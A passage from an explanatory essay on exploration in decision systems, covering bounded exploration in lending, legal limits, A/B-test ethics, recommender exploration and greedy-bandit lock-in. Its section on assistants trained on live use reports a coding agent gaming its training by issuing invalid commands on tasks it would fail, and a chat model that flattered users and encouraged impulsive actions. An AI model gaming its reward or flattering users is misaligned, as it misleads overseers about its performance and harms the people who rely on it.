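An exploring policy must give even the least promising applicant some chance of a loan. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) instead limits the tests to a range just below the cut-off. The lender approves each applicant in that range with a small probability and nobody below it.

The lender sets the lower limit using its current estimate of how scores are distributed among people who would default. It picks a reference percentile in that distribution, say the 60th, and places the limit as many percentiles below it as the cut-off is above it. If the cut-off is at the 80th percentile, the limit is at the 40th. A more cautious lender could use the 70th percentile as its reference, which raises the limit to the 60th.

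After each batch of loans, the lender moves the reference point to the median score of the defaulters in this range. If the estimate was right, about half of them fall on each side and the point does not move. When updating, the lender also discards most of the results from above the cut-off, because they would otherwise outweigh the few from below and push the estimates up.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth if the distributions have a single peak and only one feature of each is unknown. In their simulations, a lender that never explored kept overestimating typical scores and made mistakes at an increasing rate. Exploring without a lower limit corrected the estimates fastest and led to the fewest wrong decisions. But the bounded method did better when the researchers gave much more weight to loans far below the cut-off. The choice therefore depends on whether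 the riskiest applicants also cause the largest losses.

Bounded exploration doesn't test applicants with very low scores and relies instead on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Good borrowers whose scores wrongly put them below the limit will never get a test loan. Estimates for small groups can also take a long time to correct. In a test on US census data, the estimate for one group with 1,080 members was still wrong when the data ran out. Yang and colleagues add that their method has no fairness rule for who receives the exploratory approvals, so the lender has to decide separately how to divide the burden.

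### Smaller loans and optimistic models

A lender can also make each test cheaper. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, consider giving test applicants a smaller loan or a lower credit limit. The results can mislead, because some people who would default on a large loan can repay a small one.

In the worked example, suppose the test loans are a tenth of the normal size, and half of those who would default on a full loan repay the small one. The 500 loans now earn an expected 1,500 instead of losing 20,000, before processing costs, which do not shrink with the loan. They also cause 50 small defaults instead of 100 large ones. But if the true repayment rate on full loans is 77.5%, the lender will see a rate of about 89% on the small ones, which is above the break-even point of 85.7%. A lender that assumed full loans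 would be repaid at the same rate would start making them in this band and lose an average of 57.5 on each. To learn how repayment of small loans relates to repayment of large ones, the lender has to make some of both.

Exploration costs least when no single mistake is expensive. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulated debt collection with a million borrowers per run. Exploring in 8% of decisions lowered the system's score by only about 0.5%, though the paper did not measure the effect on cash collected. A lender that approved a random 8% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse would usually lose far more, because one default in the worked example wipes out the profit from six repaid loans.

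Pacchiano and colleagues choose test applicants with an optimistic model instead of a lottery. Their method, PLOT, works as follows.

1. The model predicts whether each new applicant will repay.
2. If it predicts that an applicant won't, the method may add that person to the training data with a made-up label of "repaid" and retrain a copy of the model.
3. If the retrained copy now predicts repayment, the lender approves the loan and later replaces the made-up label with the real result.

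A made-up label has a large effect when the model has seen few similar people and almost none when it has seen thousands. The model therefore stops repeating mistaken approvals as real defaults come in. In Pacchiano and colleagues' tests, PLOT was three to five times more likely to overturn a wrong refusal than a correct one.

This result may not apply to lending. The three datasets covered incomes, the success of a bank's marketing calls, and handwritten digits, but not loan repayments. The method also assumes that a good loan gains as much as a bad one loses, so it approves anyone with a predicted repayment rate above 50%. Suppose instead that the cut-off is 85.7% and that 80 of 100 similar borrowers have repaid. If the model simply averages their results, adding one made-up success raises the rate to only 80.2%, which is still too low for approval. The made-up success would have to count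 as much as 40 real borrowers to reach the cut-off. The proof that regret grows only logarithmically also requires every applicant's repayment probability to be some distance from the cut-off, which rules out the borderline cases that a lender most wants to test.

### Learning from differences between loan officers

Some lenders already have the data they need because their staff disagree. If one officer refuses people whom another would approve, the lenient officer's loans show whether such applicants repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) sets out when this works.

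Suppose two officers see similar applicants, assigned at random. The strict officer approves 60% of them, and 57% of all her applicants receive a loan and repay it. For the lenient officer the figures are 70% and 65%. The lenient officer's extra approvals make up 10% of applicants and add 8 points of repaid loans, so the extra borrowers repay about 80% of the time:

(0.65 − 0.57) / (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.80.

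That reading assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves. It also assumes that the officers differ in how they decide but in nothing else that affects repayment. To treat 80% as the rate for all applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the lender must also assume, roughly, that no unrecorded trait affects both how the officers' decisions differ and how likely people are to repay. Chen and colleagues consider this too strong for many real cases. Without it, the lender knows only that between 65% and 95% of all applicants would repay, because the lenient officer refused 30% and any number of them might have repaid. The lender cannot tell from a range that wide whether lending would break even.

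The method also gives no information about people whom every officer refuses, and it cannot be used where no officer is involved. The American online lender audited in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), for example, approves and prices every loan automatically. A lender that replaces its officers with one model therefore loses a source of information it may not have known it had. Before making the change, it should save the old decisions and a record of who made them.

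Statistical corrections without such variation are less reliable. One such correction, "reject inference", uses data on approved applicants to estimate how refused ones would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a German bank's records of 9,780 applications. The bank approved 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. The paper concludes that the data cannot identify the quantity the correction is meant to supply. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, over repeated retraining, reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while its recall (the share of relevant cases it finds) collapses.

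### What the law allows

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lottery among applicants with similar scores does not in itself violate this rule, but a lottery open only to one racial group generally would. Yang and colleagues' model allows a separate cut-off for each group, which US lenders generally cannot adopt for race or sex. For most loans other than mortgages, lenders are not allowed to ask about race, which makes it hard to track which racial groups bear the burden of exploration.

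Lenders must also notify refused applicants, normally within 30 days, and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. This is manageable if the lottery only adds approvals, because applicants who lose it scored below the cut-off anyway. A lender that refused qualified applicants at random would have no credit reason to give them.

Letting staff choose the test applicants carries its own legal risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* cites *Miller v. Countrywide Bank*, a 2008 ruling in which a federal court rejected "market forces" as a justification for racial differences in loan terms. It is less settled whether a neutral rule can break the Act merely because its effects are unequal. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing that form of liability from its rules.

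The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". From then on, lenders will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and people it harms will be able to ask for an explanation. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later training data. A greedy cut-off creates this kind of feedback loop, so the Act gives lenders a reason to consider exploration, although it does not require it.

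Another EU law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, limits random approvals more tightly. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. A lender may grant consumer credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. The directive sets no percentage, so a test loan to someone with an 80% chance of repaying may be lawful. A loan to someone the lender expects to default is unlawful, so the lender can't meet Kilbertus and colleagues' condition that every applicant has a chance of approval, and has to keep its exploration close to the cut-off.

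## Personalisation: judge experiments on users who have not agreed

Someone who takes an exploratory loan has at least applied for one, but people scrolling through a feed rarely know that a system is exploring. A recommendation system explores when it places an unfamiliar video among familiar ones to test whether anyone watches it. An advertising system may show a new advert more often than its estimated click rate justifies, and a messaging system may vary when it sends notifications. Companies also run A/B tests, which randomly assign each user one of two versions of a product.

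A user usually loses very little from a single trial. Suppose people click on 5% of the items a news app expects them to like and 3% of its exploratory items. Each exploratory item means 0.02 fewer clicks on average. If the app shows 10 million people 100 items a day and 5% of those are exploratory, each person makes an average of 0.1 fewer clicks a day. But that is 50 million trials a day, so a harm that follows one trial in a million would affect about 50 people daily.

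Companies need this many users because the effects they look for are tiny. A test needs about 3 million users per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 5% to 5.05%. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week test on tens of millions of members of a video service. Explaining the recommendations raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and sessions in which people found something to watch by 0.3%.

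Smaller tests expose fewer people but can give badly misleading results. A study of 919 visits found that rounding the corners of a button raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi (2026) describes three replications, each with 1.9 to 2.8 million users. Their estimates of the effect ranged from 0.16% to 0.73%, and none was clearly different from zero.

### When variation stops being harmless

Most of these trials change the order of a list or the colour of a button, and a user who dislikes the result scrolls past it with no further loss. But trials that affect mood, health or money can cause harm that continues after the person closes the app. If a bank delays low-balance warnings for half its customers to see whether they notice, some of them will pay overdraft fees that they would have avoided. Children need more protection in any of these areas because they are less able to recognise a harmful effect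 or to leave.

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* makes a similar distinction for health researchers. It considers the risk of A/B tests on social media usually minimal, although users don't consent to them and in most cases don't know about them. For sensitive topics or possibly deceptive methods, it suggests using a website the researchers control, where they can ask for consent or explain the experiment afterwards.

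An operator should classify a trial by the worst plausible effect on the most vulnerable person it can reach. A diet advert may be trivial for most adults but dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder, and the operator cannot see that difference in the average click rate.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute concerns a week in January 2012, when Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who interact only online. Facebook withheld some posts containing a positive word in one experiment and some containing a negative word in the other. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

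The researchers then counted emotional words in what people wrote. When the feed had fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of all words, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it had fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06.

Participants wrote about 122 million words, or roughly 180 each, so the largest of these effects amounts to one fewer positive word for every five or six people. Kramer and his co-authors argued that effects this small still matter. They estimated that, at Facebook's scale in early 2013, even their smallest effect would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

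Word counts measure mood only indirectly, since people may write less cheerfully out of tact when their friends seem unhappy. The averages also cannot show whether the week seriously harmed a few people. The small effect is therefore good evidence that most users came to little harm, but weak evidence about users who were already depressed.

The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, which decided that its human-research programme did not cover the experiment because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. After publication, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He considered it appropriate to have published the paper but was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully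 consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

People do not learn from a general policy on data use that a company may deliberately make their feed gloomier for a week. Facebook could have asked for volunteers and told them that the mix of posts might change, without saying in which direction. The sample would have been smaller and less representative, but that was a reasonable trade-off for a trial meant to alter people's emotions.

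### What research-ethics rules cover

The main US regulations on human research, the Common Rule, apply to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities extend them to their other research. As Verma acknowledged, Facebook had no obligation to follow them when it collected its data. A company that tests its own product with its own money usually has no obligation either. Exceptions include Food and Drug Administration rules for clinical tests of drugs and devices, and a Maryland law that extends the federal protections to privately funded research.

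European law regulates some aspects of personalisation. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, and online platforms may not use profiling to target adverts at children. The EU AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause significant harm. None of these laws requires a company to consult an ethics board before an ordinary A/B test.

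Mollen's proposal to apply the same ethical requirements to companies and universities would close this gap, but fully reviewing every change to a button would waste effort. Someone outside the product team could briefly screen the trials and send only those that touch on mood, health, money or children to full review.

### Why object to the test and not the policy?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) contains the strongest reply to critics of A/B testing. Companies constantly impose untested changes on everyone without asking. If giving everyone A is acceptable, and giving everyone B is equally acceptable, it is hard to see why giving each to half the users should require special permission.

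Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues found that people often object to experiments. In four of the experiments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made the same complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by that policy either.

In seven of the scenarios, separate groups judged policy A, policy B and a randomised test of the two. The last column below sums the objections to the two policies.

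| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | Object to the test | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
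| Health worker recruitment | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |

That column matters because of a criticism by Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) in *Experimentation Aversion*. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, a test that serves one or the other will draw objections from 60%, even if none of them dislike experiments. Objections to the two policies could account for all the objections to the test in every row except poverty relief, where the figures are almost equal. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how people would have rated the policy they liked less. The average was 3.44 out of 5, against 3.48 for the experiments, so this comparison no longer showed an aversion to experiments.

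Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked each of 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the test lower than whichever policy they liked less. About 24% of participants objected to the test but to neither policy. Although 44% ranked the test as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

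Later work has not settled how general the effect is. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) presented seven replications with 5,200 participants and concluded that the evidence for a common pattern was insufficient. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) pointed out that the one direct replication had reproduced the aversion, while the other six had changed the scenarios in several ways. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues) surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both alternatives. Aversion was lowest for tests of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where nobody could suppose that experts already knew the answer.

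People also seem more willing to experiment when they make the decision themselves. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways of encouraging poor households to replace old refrigerators. In one group, 39% considered a randomised test the most moral option. In another group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the test.

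In some settings, a substantial minority of people dislike experiments themselves, but the size of that minority depends heavily on the question asked. Most of these scenarios involve hospitals or public policy, so the results may not carry over to a video feed.

Whatever the surveys show, Meyer and colleagues' argument is sound when the operator could defensibly give either option to everyone. It does not justify the Facebook study, because few users would accept a permanent filter on their friends' good news. The argument also requires that neither option is known to be worse, a condition similar to clinical equipoise, but exploration often means giving someone the option that looks worse. Before a test, the operator can ask whether it would announce either version as its policy for all users. If it would not announce one of them, it needs consent from the people who will get that version.

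### What a greedy recommender leaves out

A greedy recommender can narrow what each person sees, just as a greedy policy can get stuck on one treatment. Someone who watches two cooking videos may get more cooking videos and never see one about astronomy. New items are at a disadvantage with every user because the system has no evidence yet that anyone likes them.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) measured the narrowing in a randomised experiment on Spotify. Personalised recommendations led people to stream about 29% more podcasts but reduced the diversity of what each person heard by about 11%. Users' listening also became less alike. People evidently wanted the recommended podcasts, so the narrowing does not prove harm, but they could not compare those podcasts with ones they never saw.

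The effect may grow with time. In simulations for *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each person's consumption became steadily less diverse under every algorithm and dataset as the recommender kept learning from its own results. Comparing only the final outcomes at different levels of use could suggest the opposite, that heavier reliance on recommendations increased individual diversity. To learn whether its system is narrowing people's choices, an operator therefore has to follow the same users over time.

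Showing more varied items does not necessarily help users. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) tested two approaches on a platform with billions of users. The first made the system's choices more random, which made recommendations more varied, but the platform's measure of enjoyment did not rise significantly, and at a stronger setting it fell slightly. The second gave the system four times the usual reward when someone liked an item on a topic they had not interacted with in the past week. Over six weeks, the enjoyment measure rose and people returned on more days, although recommendations were about as varied as under the first approach at its stronger setting.

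Choosing the right people for a trial can also reduce the number who are shown something they don't like. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Google tested on short videos. The system keeps a running estimate of the share of viewers a new video satisfies, and does not show the video to anyone whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below that estimate. Suppose a video has satisfied 60 of its first 100 viewers. Starting from no prior preference, the cut-off is about 50%, so someone with a predicted satisfaction of 45% will not see it. If the video had satisfied 6 of its first 10 viewers instead, the cut-off would be about 31%, and the same person could still see it.

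In the live test, the filter reduced exploratory showings by 20%, while two measures of satisfaction rose by 50% and 40%. The number of videos that the main system could recommend still grew by 10%. The wasteful exploration had therefore been making users less satisfied while giving the platform little useful information.

### Did users gain, or only the platform?

An ordinary A/B test tends to miss the long-term benefit of exploration. If users in the test group discover a good new video, the system also starts recommending it to the control group, so the difference between the groups disappears. Wang and colleagues avoided this by dividing the videos as well as the users.

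A live test on Dewu, a Chinese shopping app, shows how the benefit spreads within a system. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) added a source of unfamiliar recommendations for 10% of users. About 27% of the items from that source were novel. About 16% of the items from the other sources were novel, compared with 14% in the control group, apparently because those sources had picked up the interests that the new one uncovered. People saw almost 5% more novelty overall, but viewing time rose by only 0.15%.

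A larger catalogue helps creators and the platform whether or not it helps viewers. Extra visits and viewing time are also ambiguous, because people may come back for something they value or because the app has become harder to stop using. The satisfaction gains in Google's test are better evidence of a benefit to users. A team could also ask a random sample of users several weeks later whether they are glad they found the new items and whether they wish they had spent less time on the app.

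The benefit of exploration also varies between people. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) uses film and music data to argue that each user has a point beyond which more novelty stops helping. In a behavioural study of more than 600 people, *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* found that adding some exploratory items had little effect on short-term satisfaction, but the response was not proportional to the amount of exploration. A fixed quota for everyone will therefore be too much for some users.

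### Users who can refuse

A recommender can only suggest, so a diner who expects to like one restaurant more than another will usually go there, even if visiting the other would help later diners. The simplest solution is to tell people which suggestions are exploratory and let them decide. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) tested this with 94 people by moving exploratory items into a separate, labelled list. Participants gave more feedback on those items than when the system mixed them in unannounced, and they trusted the labelled version more. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) goes further by letting users switch exploration on.

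When too few people volunteer, a platform can induce exploration by choosing what to disclose. Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry analysed this idea in 2014. Suppose restaurant A satisfies either 80% or 40% of diners, with equal probability, so newcomers expect 60%. They expect 52% from restaurant B, though its true rate could be as high as 90%. The first diners all choose A, and the platform learns from them whether A's rate is 80% or 40%.

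If the platform publishes that result and A is good, nobody will try B. So the platform keeps the result private and recommends B to everyone if A is poor, and to a random 10% of diners if A is good. A diner who is recommended B cannot tell which case applies, but there is a 91% chance that A is poor. A's expected rate is therefore about 44%, so the diner does better by following the recommendation. The method would still work if the platform sent up to 43% of diners to B when A was good.

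The platform does not have to lie about the rule. The calculation assumes that diners know it, and the platform could print it on every page. But when A is good, the platform knowingly sends some diners to B, at an expected loss to them of 28 percentage points of satisfaction. That may be acceptable for a meal if people have agreed to the rule, but not for a choice of medicine, where withholding the latest results would defeat informed consent. The method also fails if diners can read reviews elsewhere or do not trust the platform.

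### Health prompts with limits on the odds

Mobile-health researchers can explore more openly, because participants join a trial knowing that an app will vary its messages. In the Oralytics trial, which ran in 2023 and 2024, an algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each participant a prompt about brushing their teeth. It learned which prompts seemed to help but always kept the chance of sending one between 20% and 80%.

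Over 140 decisions, each person could therefore expect at least 28 prompts and at least 28 occasions without one. The upper limit prevents the app from prompting someone every time, and the lower one prevents it from ending the prompts after a few failures. The limits also reduce how much a few unusual results can distort later analysis. In a weighted estimate, a result from a choice the app had a 20% chance of making counts five times, compared with 20 times for the lender's applicants who had a 5% chance of approval.

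Continued exploration is useful because people get used to prompts. In HeartSteps, a six-week 2019 study of 44 adults, suggestions to be active at first raised step counts over the next half hour by 66%, but the effect shrank as the study went on. A system that stopped exploring after the first week would have missed the change. The limits force the app to send some prompts that it predicts will be useless. That is a small burden on users of a toothbrushing app, but a designer should not use the same floor for messages to someone at risk of suicide, for whom the wrong message, or none, could be dangerous.

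### Assistants that learn from live use

Developers have begun to train AI assistants on how users respond to them. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described retraining its autocomplete model on live responses several times a day. In a simplified example, the model earns 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets zero if it suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward of a suggestion is

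0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Each trial is cheap because the programmer sees the suggestion before accepting it.

The company applied the method to its coding agent in 2026, with a new version as often as every five hours. It reported that the agent had learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded examples with invalid commands. In a 2025 paper, Meta researchers described training a chatbot to earn more "love" reactions. These reactions rose by 28% in live tests, but the researchers warned that the model could exploit that measure too.

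Relying on user approval can also reward harmful behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chat model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. Small A/B tests suggested that users liked the result, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The A/B tests had measured users' immediate approval, which the flattery increased.

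A developer that deploys its best model and trains on the conversations that follow is running a greedy policy, not exploring. Users who agree to let a company learn from their chats have not agreed to receive worse answers, so consent should distinguish between the two. A worse answer hardly matters when someone wants a recipe, but a person asking about chest pain should always get the best answer the system has.

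The stakes are higher still for personal agents that send email and make purchases. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a day for each of a million users, 1% of them exploratory. If one exploratory action in 10,000 causes a serious loss, such as a message that costs someone a job offer, about 20 people a day will suffer one. A user can ignore a bad recommendation, but cannot recall an email once someone has read it. The email's recipient, like the cyclist beside a test car, has not agreed to take part in the experiment.

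Such an agent can do most of its exploring before it acts. It can show its user two drafts and learn from the choice, or propose an unfamiliar shop and wait for approval before paying. Developers can test riskier behaviour on simulated inboxes and accounts with no real money. When the agent acts without approval, it should take the action its user most likely wants, and if it is unsure what that is, it should ask first.

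## Estimate how likely a greedy policy is to get stuck, and what that costs

A greedy policy gets stuck when unlucky early results push the best arm's average below another arm's. The policy then stops choosing the best arm, so it gets no new results that could correct the low average. An operator who rules out exploration should know how likely this is and how much reward the system would lose.

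Zhou and colleagues prove that a greedy policy settles on the arm whose running average would have the highest low point if the policy used that arm for ever. If the best arm's average dips to 42% at some point and the other arm's never goes below 45%, the policy will drop the best arm by the time it reaches the dip and won't return.

The same reasoning works when the policy starts with more warm-up data, and it gives a rough estimate of the chance of lock-in. For two arms with success rates near 50% and n warm-up results each, a normal approximation gives

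P(lock-in) ≈ 2 × (1 − Φ(x))², where x = gap × √n / 0.71.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and the gap is the difference between the two success rates. For the 60/50 example with one result per arm, the formula gives 39%, which is within the 29% to 44% range found earlier.

| Warm-up results per arm | Gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 34% | 43% |
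| 30 | 10% | 24% | 38% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 11% | 30% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 2.4% | 19% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 7% |

A hundred results per arm is plenty for a gap of 0.10 and far too few for a gap of 0.02.

### More data and mild optimism

Lock-in still has a probability of 21% after ten trials, as the table shows. An arm that succeeds 60% of the time fails all ten with a probability of only 0.01%, but lock-in doesn't require a complete failure like the one in the textbook example, where the best arm fails its only trial.

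Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that this holds generally. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, see the results of everyone before them, and choose one of two products. If they all go by the averages, they act together as a greedy policy. The chance that nobody ever chooses the better product is at least

(c₁/√n) × e^(−c₂ × n × gap²),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. While the gap is smaller than about 1/√n, the exponential factor hardly matters, so a hundred times as much warm-up data lowers this minimum only tenfold. Once the gap is larger than that, extra data helps quickly.

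The proof uses two levels, one slightly above the other. The greedy policy gets stuck on the worse arm if the better arm's average is below the lower level when the warm-up ends and the worse arm's average stays above the upper level forever. These events depend on different arms' results, so they are independent, and the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities.

Mild optimism reduces the risk of lock-in. Suppose customers add a margin of √(η/n) to an arm's average after n results, where η measures how optimistic they are. The chance of lock-in falls exponentially as η rises, but it stays above zero for any fixed η, so regret is still linear. UCB rules avoid this by letting η grow with the logarithm of the horizon. Pessimism doesn't help. Banihashem and colleagues also find that regret grows only logarithmically if a small fixed share of customers use margins as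 wide as a UCB rule's, because their choices produce enough data for everyone else.

A greedy policy can get stuck even when its prior is correct. Suppose such a prior gives expected success rates of 60% for arm 1 and 50% for arm 2. A policy that always takes the arm with the higher expected rate then has at least a 10% chance of never trying arm 2, and in some of those cases arm 2 is the better arm. Arm 1's expected lead over arm 2 starts at 0.1 and changes as results arrive, but its average over all possible histories stays at 0.1. The policy tries arm 2 only after the lead has fallen to zero or below, so the histories in which it never tries arm 2 must contribute at least 0.1 to the average. Since the lead can never exceed 1, the probability of those histories is at least 0.1.

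Users who make several decisions in a row have their own reason to explore, for example when someone asks an AI model for several versions of a CV and keeps the best. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* examines whether this prevents lock-in. In its model, each user makes a fixed number of decisions, incurs a small penalty for each attempt, and plans those decisions as well as possible given everyone's earlier results. Regret still grows linearly, whether users care about their total, best or worst result. Users explore a little for their own benefit, but once an arm's record is bad enough, they make too few decisions for trying it to be worthwhile.

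### Decoys: when one arm's results carry information about another

In practice, unlike in the cases so far, one arm's results often give information about the others. For example, a sale at one price is evidence about demand at the next price. If an operator knows that two arms' success rates add up to 110%, a greedy policy that observes a 50% rate on one arm can infer a rate of 60% for the other and switch to it without ever having tried it.

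Slivkins and colleagues work out exactly when such knowledge is enough. They assume the policy has a finite list of possible accounts of the rewards, one of which is true. Each account gives an average reward for every arm. Before each decision, the policy picks the account that fits the results so far with the smallest total squared error, then takes the arm with the highest average reward in that account.

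An inferior arm is self-identifiable if its true average is enough to show that it is inferior, meaning that every account on the list that gives the arm this average ranks some other arm higher. The problem is self-identifiable if every inferior arm is. Otherwise, the list contains a decoy, a false account that gives an inferior arm its true average and ranks that arm first.

Suppose a hospital has three treatments and knows that one of three accounts is right.

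| Account | A succeeds | B succeeds | C succeeds | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 50% | 70% | 40% | B |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% | A |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 60% | C |

Account 3 is false but harmless in the long run. It leads a policy to use treatment C and predicts that 60% of patients will recover. Only 40% do, so the policy eventually drops the account. Account 2 is a decoy. A policy that adopts it uses treatment A, and the account correctly predicts that half of the patients will recover. Accounts 1 and 2 make the same prediction about A, so no number of results from A can distinguish them.

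With one warm-up result per treatment, there is an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that B and C both fail, which makes account 2 the best fit. Only a bad run on A could then make account 3 fit better, and there is about a 65% chance that this never happens. The policy therefore has at least a 12% chance of using A forever. Using A loses 0.2 successes per patient, so the expected loss over 10,000 patients is at least 230 successes. If account 2 gave A a success rate of 60% instead, A's results would show that account 2 was wrong, and there would be no decoy.

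Slivkins and colleagues prove both halves of the general result. Let K be the number of arms and T₀ the number of warm-up decisions. Let Γ be the smallest non-zero difference, on any arm, between the true account and another account on the list. If the problem is self-identifiable, then after t decisions, with any warm-up data, a greedy policy's expected regret is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² × (a constant) × log t.

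If there is a decoy and the warm-up tries each arm once, the greedy policy has a positive probability of using the decoy's arm forever, so its expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

The first half holds because, when the policy uses an inferior arm many times, the arm's average gets so close to its true value that any account that is wrong about the arm fits the data worse than the true account. The policy must then adopt an account that is right about the arm. By self-identifiability, every such account ranks another arm higher, so the policy stops using the inferior one.

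The proof of the second half combines two events. The first is that the warm-up results on the other arms happen to be close to the decoy's figures. The second is that the average on the decoy's arm always stays close to its true value. While both hold, the decoy fits best and the policy uses only the decoy's arm, which produces no results that could contradict the decoy. The two events are independent because they concern different arms, and each has a positive probability.

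That probability can be tiny. The proof guarantees only that it is at least e^(−c × K/Γ²), where c is an unspecified constant and Γ is now measured from the decoy. In the hospital example, K is 3 and Γ is 0.2, so with c equal to 1 the guaranteed minimum is about 3 in 10³³, while the direct calculation gave at least 12%. The theorem also assumes normally distributed noise instead of successes and failures. An operator can use the theorem to find out whether lock-in is possible, but needs a simulation to estimate how likely it is.

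Greedy policies succeed on self-identifiable problems because those problems are easy, so the positive half of the result is less favorable to them than it seems. Slivkins and colleagues show that any algorithm has sublinear regret on such a problem as long as it avoids arms that the data have already shown, with high confidence, to be inferior.

Most familiar reward structures have decoys. In a linear structure, each feature of an arm adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose a friendly message earns +0.6 and a formal one −0.6, while sending it in the morning adds 0.2 and sending it in the evening subtracts 0.2. The best choice is a friendly morning message, which earns 0.8. A policy that always sends friendly messages in the evening earns 0.4. It would also earn 0.4 if tone were worth only ±0.3 and evening added 0.1 while morning subtracted 0.1. Under those false values, friendly evening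 messages are the best choice.

In a Lipschitz structure, the operator knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. Suppose neighbouring doses of a drug differ by at most 10 percentage points in success rate, and the policy has settled on a dose that works for 50% of patients. A model in which success falls by 10 points with every step away from that dose fits all the policy's results and makes the dose look best. Slivkins and colleagues prove that decoys exist for almost all linear and Lipschitz bandit problems without contexts. Linear problems with contexts may or may not have decoys, depending on how varied the cases are.

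An operator can apply this idea without the mathematics by asking, for each arm the system might settle on, whether some believable account makes that arm the best and also fits the results it actually gives. If so, the arm fails the test, and a greedy system could get stuck on it. Refusing loan applicants fails badly, because a refusal earns the lender zero whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

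### Dynamic pricing: the uninformative price

Researchers first studied this problem in pricing. A seller's software fits a demand curve to past sales, sets the price that would bring in the most revenue on that curve, and refits the curve as new sales arrive. Slivkins and colleagues cite proofs that this can fail even when the true demand curve is a straight line.

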